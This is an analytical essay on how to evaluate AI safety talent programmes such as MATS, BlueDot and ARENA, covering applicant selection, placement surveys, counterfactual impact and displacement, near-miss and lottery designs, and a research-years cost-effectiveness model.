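As applications increase, selectors' accuracy matters more. In winter 2023–24, MATS admitted 15% of 429 applicants, although individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. In a later forum discussion, someone speaking for MATS put the acceptance rate for summer 2025 at 4.3% of those who completed the first stage, compared with 33% in summer 2022.

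MATS defended its demanding application process because it believed that a small share of fellows would account for most of the programme's impact, and because it preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one, given how valuable mentors' time was. One mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on an open research problem. By summer 2026, according to MATS (2026), the first form took only one to two hours, and later stages involved references, coding tests, work tests and interviews.

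A simple calculation shows how much a programme could gain by admitting a smaller share of its applicants. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and applicants' scores correlate with their later performance at 0.5, where 0 means the scores are useless and 1 means they are perfect. If the programme admits the top 15%, its fellows will on average be 0.78 standard deviations better than the average applicant. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one of the average.) With five times as many equally good applicants for twice as many places, it could admit the top 6% and raise the advantage to 0.99 standard deviations.

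Improving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.64 would have the same effect without any more applicants. A programme that already rejects most applicants might therefore gain more from a better work test than from more advertising. This depends on whether the test can be improved, and it is unclear how accurate current selection is.

#### An unsigned analysis of MATS's applicants

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned website dated 10 May, appears to address this directly. It presents an analysis of MATS's application data, with about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026. MATS does not seem to have published these figures itself. They are plausible in scale, since the previous summer's 98 fellows at an acceptance rate of 4.3% would imply about 2,300 applicants, but that doesn't make the rest of the analysis reliable.

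Its most striking claim is that a commercial coding test predicted whom MATS admitted in three earlier programmes but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. According to the companion page on earlier cohorts, all the application data together could explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three programmes. The main page summarises this as "at most" about 25%, which is too low for the programme at 34%. The samples were also small, at 37 to 58 fellows each.

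Mentors rated only the people who got in, so even if the figures are genuine, they do not show that the coding test is useless. If a test screens out everyone who can't program and the remaining fellows all program well, differences between their scores will predict little about their research, even though the test kept out many people who would have failed. MATS's own report for winter 2023–24 shows this kind of narrowing, as 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect coding score compared with 15% of applicants.

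Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of success, too. A mentor who likes a fellow may score them highly on everything. In the forum discussion, the person speaking for MATS said mentors' ratings had consistently risen, but the unsigned analysis shows them nearly flat over four programmes. A critic replied that rising ratings might only mean that more mentors wanted machine-learning skill and MATS had become good at supplying it. On that view, a programme could predict its mentors' ratings perfectly and still choose people who care too little about the dangers the programme is meant to reduce.

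In winter 2023–24, one MATS mentor tried a more direct way to judge people, taking 30 into a remote training phase and choosing 10 for the main programme, mostly on how they did in a two-week research sprint. Watching people work is likely to be more accurate than reading about them, but the process took five weeks of their time, and two-thirds did not get in. MATS thought the training was probably worthwhile even for those who were not chosen, and some former trainees agreed.

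Employers could share the cost of such trials. One career changer pointed to the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States, in which graduates of any subject took a single national assessment that every federal agency recognised. Those who passed got two paid years to find out whether government work suited them. AI safety's many employers want different things, so a common test could cover only basic skills such as writing clearly and analysing a problem. It would still spare applicants from proving those skills separately to several organisations.

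A programme can also test its own selection process by admitting a few applicants in each round who narrowly missed the cut-off, without telling mentors which ones they are. If, after several rounds, mentors rate these fellows as highly as those just above the cut-off, further tests to separate the two groups would waste time. Clearly lower ratings would be good evidence that the selectors can distinguish between the groups.

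## Estimating how many people a programme adds

Good selection makes a programme's effect harder to measure. The more able and committed the people MATS picks, the more of them would probably have entered AI safety without it, like Hana. Nearly all the published data are about where graduates work.

### Where graduates work

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Of roughly 157 alumni, 72 replied (46%). Of those who replied, 56 (78%) were doing alignment work (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), either for an employer or independently. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the roughly 85 who didn't reply were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. Alumni whose careers have gone well are probably more likely to reply, so the true share is probably below 78%, but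 the survey can't show how far below.

An analyst can narrow this range by looking up the people who don't reply. *2022 AI alignment course impact* describes how BlueDot did this for an online course it ran in 2022. BlueDot searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of safety work by the 342 people it had offered places, and sent them a survey in January 2024. It counted 123 people (36%) working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when it admitted them. BlueDot did not know in 2022 who attended each session, so the 342 may include people who left after a week.

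The estimate depends heavily on what counts as working in the field. MATS found that 61% of scholars were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the extension phase that followed its winter 2023–24 programme. But 33% were doing independent research and only 6%, about two people, were at technical safety organisations. Another 17% had found no employment by December 2024. Most scholars had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. A funder who cares about research output might accept the 61% figure, but it would mislead one who wants to know whether the field had jobs for these people.

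The broadest dataset is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. About 80% appeared to still be working in AI safety. Clay called this figure directional because it relied on data extracted by AI tools and on a quick judgement of who belonged to the field, without a formal definition. The profiles also include current fellows, who may raise the figure because they haven't finished their fellowships yet.

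Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards. At ERA, a Cambridge fellowship, 20% went on to another, compared with 7% at MATS. Clay thought this looked inefficient, though some people may need six months of paid training instead of three. If two fellowships each count the same graduate as a success, a funder who adds up their reports will think the field has gained two people instead of one.

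Even a complete record can credit a course with jobs it did nothing to produce. At the end of its summer 2026 course, ARENA reported that six of its 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began, but anyone who looked them up that autumn would have seen only six ARENA graduates in new safety jobs. Counting the opportunities that came from the course gives a much less impressive number than a placement rate, but a more informative one. Another six of the summer participants were in hiring processes, two of which had come about directly from spending five weeks at the London office where ARENA runs. In the previous round, four of 29 participants were in hiring processes, and one of the four credited the course.

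Few programmes publish this much. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. LASR Labs advertised only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot now says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or explain how it counted.

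Errors can also enter survey data after people have answered. The unsigned website about MATS fellow selection has a page on a survey of 123 alumni from the third quarter of 2025. The page's text gives the share of alumni at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, but its table gives 83–100%. For the latest cohort, the table lists 94% of respondents at safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap almost completely or someone coded the answers wrongly. The page also states that alumni credited connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills, but research and technical skill comes first in its list. These figures are not safe to use until someone corrects them.

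### From graduates to people added

Suppose an analyst does know where every graduate works. The number of people the programme has added is:

people added = participants × (share in the field with the programme − share without it) × (1 − displacement)

In a hypothetical fellowship, 70 of the 100 participants work in AI safety two years later. If 50 would have done so anyway, the fellowship has moved 20 people into the field. Displacement is the share of those 20 people's jobs that other suitable people would otherwise have filled. If displacement is 80%, others would have filled 16 of the jobs, so the field has gained four people.

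The next table keeps the 70% fixed and changes the two numbers that programmes rarely know.

| Share who would have entered anyway | No displacement | 50% displacement | 80% displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 people | 20 people | 8 people |
| 50% | 20 people | 10 people | 4 people |
| 65% | 5 people | 2.5 people | 1 person |

All nine versions of this fellowship could truthfully advertise that 70% of its graduates work in AI safety.

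Displacement depends on what limits the field. It will be close to 100% if employers have a fixed number of supervised places and far more good applicants than they can take, and zero if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. A course for a role that draws only a handful of qualified applicants should therefore displace fewer people than a course for junior researchers with the same placement rate.

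The simplest way to measure displacement is to ask the hiring manager, soon after each hire, who else reached the final round and what the organisation would have done if the graduate hadn't applied. None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published anything like this. The closest she found was a note by 80,000 Hours that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. That suggests 80,000 Hours affected who got those jobs, but the employers might still have found someone equally good.

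Managers' answers would need careful interpretation. If a runner-up for one safety job takes another that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains a person even though the manager reports having had an alternative. If the runner-up instead displaces a third candidate from a different job, the analyst also has to find out what happened to that candidate. Checking where a sample of runners-up were working a year later is probably enough.

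The formula also counts everyone as equally productive. If the 16 graduates who displaced someone each get 25% more done than the runner-up would have, the employers gain the equivalent of four more people, which doubles the fellowship's contribution. Commenters on the audit pointed out that a fellowship can also save employers time by screening candidates.

Displacement can be negative when participants found organisations, because they create jobs for other people. When MATS asked its alumni about other outcomes, one wrote that the safety organisation Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A founder of another group, Timaeus, thought its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

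Getting people into the field sooner also has some value. In his reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS described MATS's main goal as moving talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, not necessarily getting people hired who otherwise wouldn't be. If the 50 people in the hypothetical fellowship who would have entered anyway do so six months earlier, the field gains 25 years of work before displacement, or five years after it if displacement is again 80%. By comparison, the four people added would contribute 40 years in total if each stayed for a decade. Earlier entry matters more the sooner one expects dangerous AI, because a researcher who arrives in 2029 may be too late to help.

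### Asking participants

The easiest way to estimate how many participants would have entered the field anyway is to ask them. At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely have been doing if the programme didn't exist. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by work at a technology company on something other than alignment (21%), alignment research with a mentor (13%) and taking classes (13%). Up to 37% would therefore have been doing alignment research anyway.

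The answers cover only one winter, but the formula depends on where people would have been years later. A scholar who would have spent the winter at a software company might have joined another fellowship in the summer. One scholar named the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in Berkeley, as the alternative. But someone researching alone without a mentor or a salary might have given up by the spring, so the eventual share could be above or below 37%.

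People asked after a programme know what they gained, but grateful alumni may exaggerate it. In the 2024 survey, 78% of MATS respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" a 75% chance, MATS could be responsible for anywhere from 23% to 59% of the publications, depending on how many people chose each word. MATS could avoid this ambiguity by asking for a percentage.

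In the same survey, 30% said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thought this was possibly the most significant finding, because people willing to do unpaid research are the most likely to enter the field on their own. That is plausible, but someone might also accept an unpaid place because good mentors are hard to find elsewhere, which would suggest that the programme has a large effect.

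BlueDot also compared alumni's later careers with their applications. Of the 105 additional people working on AI safety, 85 had already wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot credited the course with accelerating their careers, but not with their entry. The other 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, and BlueDot estimated that they would not be in the field without the course. Counting only these 20 reduces the change attributed to the course from 31% of the people offered places to 6%. Neither figure accounts for displacement.

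This estimate is much more cautious than those most programmes make, but it could be too low or too high. Without the course, some of the 85 might have lost interest or failed to find a way in, and some of the 20 might have become interested anyway when ChatGPT came out, ten months after they described their plans. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that BlueDot could never know which steps people had taken because of it, since they had signed up out of an existing interest in the subject.

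AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research, an outside consultancy, to assess whether it turned participants into researchers. The estimated share who became researchers because of the camp reportedly ranges from 1.6%, which assumes that no survey non-respondents did, to a preferred figure of 7.9%. Reporting this fivefold range is more honest than assuming that non-respondents resembled respondents. Arb also warned that participants whose careers had clearly changed might not have needed the camp, since it attracts people who are already interested. Even the lower estimate could therefore be too high.

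People may be better at estimating what they would have learned without a programme than what career they would have had, since most have tried to learn something alone before. ARENA participants thought its five weeks of material would have taken them 9.6 weeks on their own. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports that 19 participants in TARA, a part-time course that teaches the same curriculum in Saturday sessions, estimated their chance of finishing it alone at 41.8% on average. If they were right, the course more than doubled the number who learned the material. These estimates don't show how many of them then entered AI safety because they had learned it.

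Open Philanthropy's surveys instead started from people who were already doing promising work, or seemed likely to, and asked what had influenced them. Such a survey can compare a fellowship with a book, a friend or a student group. If respondents have to divide a fixed number of points among their influences, two programmes can't both get full credit for one person. But the survey relies on memory, and it misses anyone whom a programme discouraged. Respondents also don't know whether somebody else would have done their job if they hadn't.

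### Comparing people just above and below the cut-off

A comparison group would provide better evidence than participants' guesses about what they would have done without the programme. A regression discontinuity design compares applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it, who may differ very little. If many more of those just above it are in the field 18 months later, the programme is the likely reason. Comparing all graduates with all rejected applicants would be less informative, because the programme picked the people it expected to do well.

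Thomas-Walters proposed doing this retrospectively. A programme would take its old application scores, use LinkedIn to find out which applicants near the cut-off now work full-time on AI safety, and check those applicants' publication records. It would define success before looking at any outcomes, and ideally the person classifying careers wouldn't know who had been admitted. Applicants gave their details for a different purpose, so the programme would need their consent or a documented legal basis, and would not publish individual results.

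Selectors are probably inaccurate enough for this to work. The audit cites data that a forum writer, LawrenceC, collected from a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that a half-point difference at the cut-off means very little.

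None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published such a comparison, or any other with people who did not take part. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, and said it would aim to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort. Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without making the investigations public. The funder may therefore know more than outsiders, who cannot check its reasoning.

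*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a rough precedent from a neighbouring field, found that applicants' scores for a student fellowship in effective altruism did not predict how involved they later became. Its author knew of only about three rejected applicants who had become involved. That might mean the fellowship had a large effect, though some rounds rejected very few people, organisers notice their own alumni more easily than strangers, and several of the measures of involvement were linked to having attended.

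#### What the comparison can and cannot measure

The most obvious difficulty is that the samples are small. Suppose a programme compares the 60 people just above its cut-off with the 60 just below, and finds that 70% of the first group and 50% of the second are in the field. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the analyst would need nearly 400 people in each group. ARENA has about 30 places and LASR Labs at most 16, so most programmes would have to pool their data over several years or with each other.

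Many programmes also don't give each applicant a single score. Mentors at MATS have traditionally chosen their own fellows, and they might rank the same person very differently. Other programmes, such as ML4Good, admit everyone above a fixed standard and adjust the size of the course. They still have a cut-off, but they don't choose it to fill a set number of places.

Some rejected applicants also keep trying. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who was turned down by Astra, OpenAI's safety fellowship and eight of nine MATS mentoring streams before the ninth accepted them. In a study of Astra, this person would count as a rejected applicant who entered the field without Astra's help. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, an unsigned page on the MATS website, reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before.

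A near-miss comparison therefore measures what one fellowship adds when the others exist, which is useful to someone deciding whether to fund Astra or MATS. It would underestimate the value of having fellowships at all, because if all of them closed, applicants would have no other fellowship to join.

Competition for jobs can make the same comparison far too favourable. For example, 50 admitted and 50 rejected applicants might later compete for 40 posts. Without the fellowship, each group would get 20. With it, admitted applicants look better to employers and get 28, leaving 12 for the rejected applicants. The hiring rates are then 56% and 24%, a gap of 32 points, but 40 people enter the field either way. An analyst who used that gap in the formula without separately estimating displacement would conclude that the fellowship had added 16 people.

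Rejection itself may also widen the gap. If some people give up on AI safety because a programme turned them down, the comparison will count their departure as a benefit of the programme. Asking rejected applicants whether they are still looking for AI safety work would help show how common this is.

A commenter who had rated hundreds of applications for ML4Good raised a different objection. They expected the best three people in a class of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and wrote that the programme existed mostly for those three. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth doesn't measure how much the programme helps the top three. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme might change more careers near the cut-off. Either could be right. The comparison is much more useful for deciding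 whether to admit ten more or ten fewer people than for deciding whether the programme should exist.

### Letting chance decide who gets in

Random assignment would remove most doubt about whether the two groups were alike, but no AI safety talent programme appears to have published a randomised trial. Several people discussing the audit suggested that MATS run one, for example by choosing twice as many good applicants as it had places for and drawing lots.

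Kidd was unconvinced, arguing that very capable AI may arrive within a few years, so every cohort matters. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and they might leave if MATS chose for them. The outcomes MATS cares about most, such as new organisations and senior appointments, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

These are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort, but weaker reasons not to hold a lottery for the last places. A mentor who has one place left and can't choose between two applicants could give both names to MATS, which would pick one at random. The mentor would still work only with someone they wanted, and if the two applicants are hard to tell apart, the mentor should expect to lose little by leaving the choice to chance. Even with twenty such pairs per round, it would take several years to get a clear answer, and MATS would have to tell applicants about the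 lottery in advance. Running the lottery at several programmes at once would produce an answer sooner.

One commenter thought it would be harsh for the best applicant to miss a place through bad luck at a critical point in their career. Another replied that rankings near the top were mostly noise, so luck already decided many cases, and an open lottery would at least make this clear. Programmes could also tell applicants who lost the lottery that they had been selected for it, which might help them elsewhere.

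A simpler experiment would assign admitted applicants at random to two versions of a programme. For example, MATS could test whether an extra hour of mentoring each week produces more than the same money spent on computing. Everyone admitted would get a place, but the experiment couldn't show whether the programme is better than no programme.

### Evidence from training in other fields

Economists have long studied scientists who narrowly missed getting grants, because public funders keep the scores of rejected applications. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren examined applicants for postdoctoral training grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. They found that a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, or roughly 20% more.

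This is encouraging for programmes that help existing researchers improve, but it is weaker evidence about programmes like BlueDot's, which aim to bring in newcomers. Applicants for a postdoctoral grant have usually spent years earning a doctorate in the subject, and the grants last much longer than a ten-week fellowship. Publication is also a doubtful measure in AI safety, where a paper in a crowded area may matter little.

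Jacob and Lefgren also studied the institutes' ordinary research grants, which are much larger. These too produced only about one extra publication each over five years, a 7% increase. One explanation they considered was that applicants who narrowly missed a grant found money elsewhere. The same could happen with AI safety fellowships now that there are so many, in which case each new one would add less than the first did.

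Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared Dutch scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an early-career grant. Thomas-Walters recommends their 2018 study as a model because the competition resembles that for a fellowship. In the eight years after the award decision, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers. This fits both worries about rejected applicants. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for fewer grants, and a later grant that goes to a winner can't go to anyone else. The winners' careers clearly benefited, but science as a whole may have gained very little.

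Her other example is Start-Up Chile, an accelerator that gave new companies cash and shared office space, and gave some of them training and mentoring as well. Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee found that companies that got the whole package did better than similar ones that narrowly missed it, but found no evidence that cash and office space alone had an effect. Start-ups are very different from alignment researchers, but the pattern agrees with what MATS alumni said in 2024. 72% of them said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. It would be worth testing whether a cheaper fellowship with good mentors and no office does almost as well.

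The closest study in effective altruism used a different method. In 2024, Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed attendees of EAGx, a series of regional conferences, and a comparison group of non-attendees, and looked at how each group changed over time. This is better than surveying attendees alone, because the same news and job market affect both groups. But people who choose to attend a conference may already be becoming more involved.

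These studies all measure participants' outcomes. The growth in NIH-funded student places, described earlier, is better evidence that funding can increase the number of people entering a field.

### Why the whole field grew

Programmes and the field have grown at the same time, but that doesn't show how much of the field's growth the programmes caused. Clay's dataset includes 218 people from MATS. If 80% of them work in AI safety, that is about 174 people, more than half of the 300-person rise in McAleese's estimate of technical staff between 2022 and 2025. The two counts don't cover exactly the same people. Even if they did, at the rates from the invented fellowship, where 50 of every 70 would have entered anyway and displacement was 80%, MATS would have added only about 10 of the 174.

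Other causes were at work in the same years.

| Possible cause | What the data should show if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| AI companies hired more safety staff | Advertised posts and pay rose before the number of applicants did |
| Governments opened AI institutes | Numbers jumped in the countries and months where the institutes opened |
| The public became more interested in AI | Applications rose everywhere at once, even for courses that had not expanded |
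| Companies moved existing staff to safety | Career histories show a new job title at the same employer |
| Training programmes expanded | Entry rose first in the cities and topics where programmes added places |

There is some evidence that public interest is bringing people into the field. ARENA received about 280 applications for one round in 2025, then about 370 and 571 for its two rounds in 2026. It had about 30 places each time, so extra places can't have caused the rise. Safety papers from people with no visible link to the field's organisations have also increased. Other field-building may have contributed, though, since a person who hears about AI risk from a BlueDot course may then apply to ARENA.

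Government hiring shows why the causes of growth are hard to separate. MATS noted that the government organisations its scholars wanted at the winter 2023–24 career fair had not existed the summer before. GovAI lists the UK's AI Security Institute among the places its programme alumni went in 2025. A funded institute would have hired nobody if there had been no suitable applicants, and trained people might have gone back to their old jobs if there had been no institute to hire them. If both were necessary, removing either would have eliminated the whole gain. No division of such a gain into percentages is correct, and if the institute and the training programmes each claim all of it, their claims will add up to more than the growth.

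Pay and vacancies can help distinguish growth in supply from growth in demand. If programmes train more people while the number of posts stays the same, employers should see more good applicants for each post and have less reason to raise salaries. If companies and governments are competing for staff, salaries should rise and posts should take longer to fill. As with any test for a shortage, the analyst would have to look at each role separately and give vacancies more weight than pay.

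When a programme opens in different places at different times, an analyst can compare those places. If a fellowship starts in one city in 2025 and in another in 2027, the second city shows what might have happened in the first without the fellowship. The comparison fails if organisers choose cities where interest is already rising, which they have good reason to do. A funder could avoid this problem by comparing student groups or local programmes that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. Coefficient Giving has probably turned down enough proposals to try this.

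Analysts need to treat reassigned staff separately. Someone who moves from a product team to a safety team adds to safety work, but no outside fellowship had to recruit them. Public profiles may not show the change, especially if a company reclassifies an existing team's work as safety, so only the companies could provide reliable numbers.

The most useful single dataset would be a random sample of everyone now working in AI safety, including people who never attended a programme. It would record when each person first became interested, where they applied, who rejected them, what they did before, and whether their current job existed when they began training. Kidd has suggested something similar. Kairos is building a database, Talent Commons, in which programme participants and job applicants can agree to share their information. If Talent Commons includes rejected applicants and runners-up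 for jobs as well as successful graduates, analysts could use it to estimate both missing numbers in the formula.

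## Comparing programmes by cost

Besides knowing how many people a programme adds, a funder needs to know what they cost and how useful they are. Spending $100,000 to add four researchers might be better value than spending $5 million to add ten. Both are hard to compare with a conference workshop that recruits nobody but persuades some professors to study something more relevant to AI safety.

The most explicit attempt to compare such different programmes on one scale is a model built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that does safety research and field-building. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, published in July 2023, applies the model to four programmes for students. CAIS also used it to assess conference events for professional researchers.

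### A unit for research

The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community. The work is done now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

Other work counts for more or less than this, depending on the researcher's type and ability and the topic's relevance. Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of work by a given type of researcher relative to an hour by a research scientist. The modellers gave professors a weight of 10, and engineers and doctoral students a weight of 0.1. Similarly, an hour from someone with ability 2 is worth two hours from an average researcher. For relevance, research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) has a weight of 10, and topics that CAIS thought had little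 to do with safety have a weight of 0.

The modellers then added up each participant's work over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (hours worked × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

They calculated this with and without the programme, multiplied the difference by the number of participants, and divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

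The simplest example is an invented programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist with a 58-year career. The programme moves their future research from a topic with relevance 0 to one with relevance 1. If productivity never changes, nobody leaves, and later research is worth as much as research today, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Ten students add 11.6 QARYs for $200,000, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

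The time discount cuts the programme's output from 58 QARYs per $1 million to 2.9. The modellers assumed that research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today. At that rate, 58 years of work starting in two years' time are worth only 2.9 years of work now.

### A range of several thousandfold

The real programmes are very different from one another. The Atlas Fellowship gave selected secondary-school students a scholarship and ten days of teaching and networking. The undergraduate course was a summer course in machine-learning safety that CAIS has since replaced. The student group is a composite of expensive, intensive groups at leading universities. The stipends pay undergraduates to do safety research. The workshop and the social took place at the NeurIPS conference.

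| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Cost per participant | QARYs per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | $80,000 | 0.4 |
| Undergraduate course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | $6,000 | 0.1 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | $2,300 | 0.3 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | $2,100 | 0.7 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | $200 | 0.6 |
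| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | $15 | 0.5 |

The last two columns are approximate because most of their figures rely on the number of participants implied by an early stage of the calculation. But they account for nearly all of the range in QARYs per $1 million. The benefit per participant varies about sixfold, while the cost per participant varies more than 5,000-fold, and ranking the programmes from lowest to highest cost per participant gives the same order as ranking them from most to fewest QARYs per $1 million.

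The table therefore depends on the assumption that a researcher who attends a conference social adds about as much as a teenager who spends ten days at Atlas. The modellers valued the Atlas student about four times as highly before adjusting for time, productivity and people leaving AI. The adjustments reduced Atlas's benefit about seventyfold, because its students would not start research for years, but reduced the social's benefit only fourteenfold. Counting each professor who attended as ten scientists also raises the social's benefit.

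The organisers included anyone who stayed more than five minutes in their rough count of attendance at the social. One reader concluded from the code that the modellers had expected 103 of 400 attendees to raise the relevance of their later research by 0.2. That would increase the average attendee's relevance by 25%, which the reader found surprising for a single social.

If only 10 of the 400 changed direction by that much, the benefit would fall from 150 QARYs to about 15, or 2,800 per $1 million. If only one did, it would be about 1.5 QARYs, or 280 per $1 million, slightly below the figure for undergraduate stipends. A $5,200 event may still be well worth running, since one good collaboration could justify it. But nobody measured whether the attendees' research changed, so the figure of 29,000 per $1 million comes from dividing a guess about career changes by a very small cost.

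### Disputes about the weights

The modellers acknowledged that their inputs were rough. Most came second-hand from practitioners after "a short moment of thought", and the modellers then adjusted them for consistency. Atlas's main organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs for their programme, so the modellers leaned towards optimism about Atlas when they were very unsure.

The relevance weights reflect CAIS's own views on which research matters. In the model, a $65,000 competition that CAIS ran on detecting trojans produces 390 QARYs per $1 million. A hypothetical $50,000 competition on making AI systems avoid seeking power produces 9,900, mainly because CAIS gives that topic a relevance of 100, compared with 10 for trojan detection. Someone who thinks the two topics are equally useful should see little difference between the competitions.

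The modellers acknowledged that a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two reasonable views on relevance. Most of their other tests, such as changing graduates' job prospects or a programme's fixed costs, changed the student results by less than a factor of about three. They argued that an explicit model lets people who disagree put in their own numbers, and they published the code so that people could do this. This is a good reason to build the model, but it doesn't make the default ranking more reliable.

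For comparison with the student programmes, the modellers included a $500,000 grant to fund a scientist for a year. They gave the scientist an ability of 10 and moved them to trojans research, with a relevance of 10. Those weights multiply to 100, and small reductions for time and productivity bring the benefit to 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. However, a reader who tried to check the ability weights could find only settings of 1 in the code, and the discussion ends without an explanation.

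The published 84 makes sense only if the calculation included the tenfold weight somewhere, so the reader may have looked in the wrong place. The result still depends heavily on that weight, because with a scientist of average ability the grant would produce only 17 QARYs per $1 million, fewer than the undergraduate course. How well student programmes compare with paying researchers directly therefore depends on how good a researcher the funder can find.

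The Anthropic researcher who disputed MATS's 2024 ranking valued engineers highly, which is also hard to reconcile with their low weight of 0.1. At that weight, a team would have to gain more than ten research engineers to justify giving up one average scientist.

People also disagree about how to value research done at different times. CAIS argued that new research topics often grow exponentially, so starting one a year earlier could leave it with 20% more researchers. At its discount rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks the best safety work has to wait for more advanced AI might instead believe that research becomes 20% more valuable each year, and would trade a year of research today for less than three months of research in eight years. That view greatly favours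 programmes for students over those for professionals. Anyone who expects AI systems to take over most safety research within a few years should discount future research even more steeply than CAIS did, which would lower Atlas's estimated value most.

QARYs also measure only technical research. Atlas had broader aims, but the model assigns no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or campaigners. The modellers suggested that a funder could set an exchange rate between QARYs and other benefits. This would keep the funder's decisions consistent, but someone would still have to decide how many research years a good regulator is worth.

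The estimates also leave out displacement. If it were 80% for the stipend students, their 340 QARYs per $1 million would fall to 68. A professor who changes topic stays in the same job and displaces nobody, so accounting for displacement would make the conference events look even better by comparison.

A dollar figure also leaves out the research that mentors give up. In the winter of 2023–24, the median MATS scholar received about 20 hours of their mentor's time. If the mentor were a professor of average ability working on trojans, 20 hours of their research would be worth one QARY (20 ÷ 2,000 × 10 × 10), which is more than the model's estimate for any student in the table. A fellowship that relies on senior researchers' time can therefore use far more resources than its budget suggests.

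### The cost of a new researcher

A simpler approach is to divide a programme's cost by the number of researchers it produces. In an appeal for donations, AI Safety Camp reported a preliminary result from Arb Research of one new AI safety researcher for about every $12,000 to $30,000 spent.

The estimated cost per new researcher depends heavily on the conversion rate. Before its ninth edition, AI Safety Camp planned to spend $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends, on about 160 people, or just under $2,000 each. At Arb's preferred conversion rate of 7.9%, each new researcher would cost about $25,000, which is within the reported range. At Arb's lowest rate, 1.6%, each would cost about $122,000.

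A reader of Arb's assessment tried converting its result into QARYs and got 10 QARYs for $30,000, or 333 per $1 million. This is close to the 340 for undergraduate stipends, but the reader mistakenly thought it resembled CAIS's figure for the undergraduate course, which was only 19. By this estimate, the camp would be more than 17 times as cost-effective as the course.

The conversion itself is also doubtful. At CAIS's discount rate, if a research scientist of average ability starts work on adversarial robustness today, their entire career is worth at most 4.5 QARYs. The figure would rise to 45 if the scientist worked on trojans instead, and would be only 0.45 for an engineer working on robustness. Ten falls within this range, but the range is too wide to give that number much support.

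The cost per person also depends on whom one counts. BlueDot's 2022 alignment course cost £440 per student. If that applies to all 342 people who received offers, the total was about £150,000. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people who later worked on AI safety, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whom BlueDot thought would not have entered the field without the course. Anyone comparing this course with the camp would first have to make sure that both figures cover the same kind of person.

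#### Newer figures

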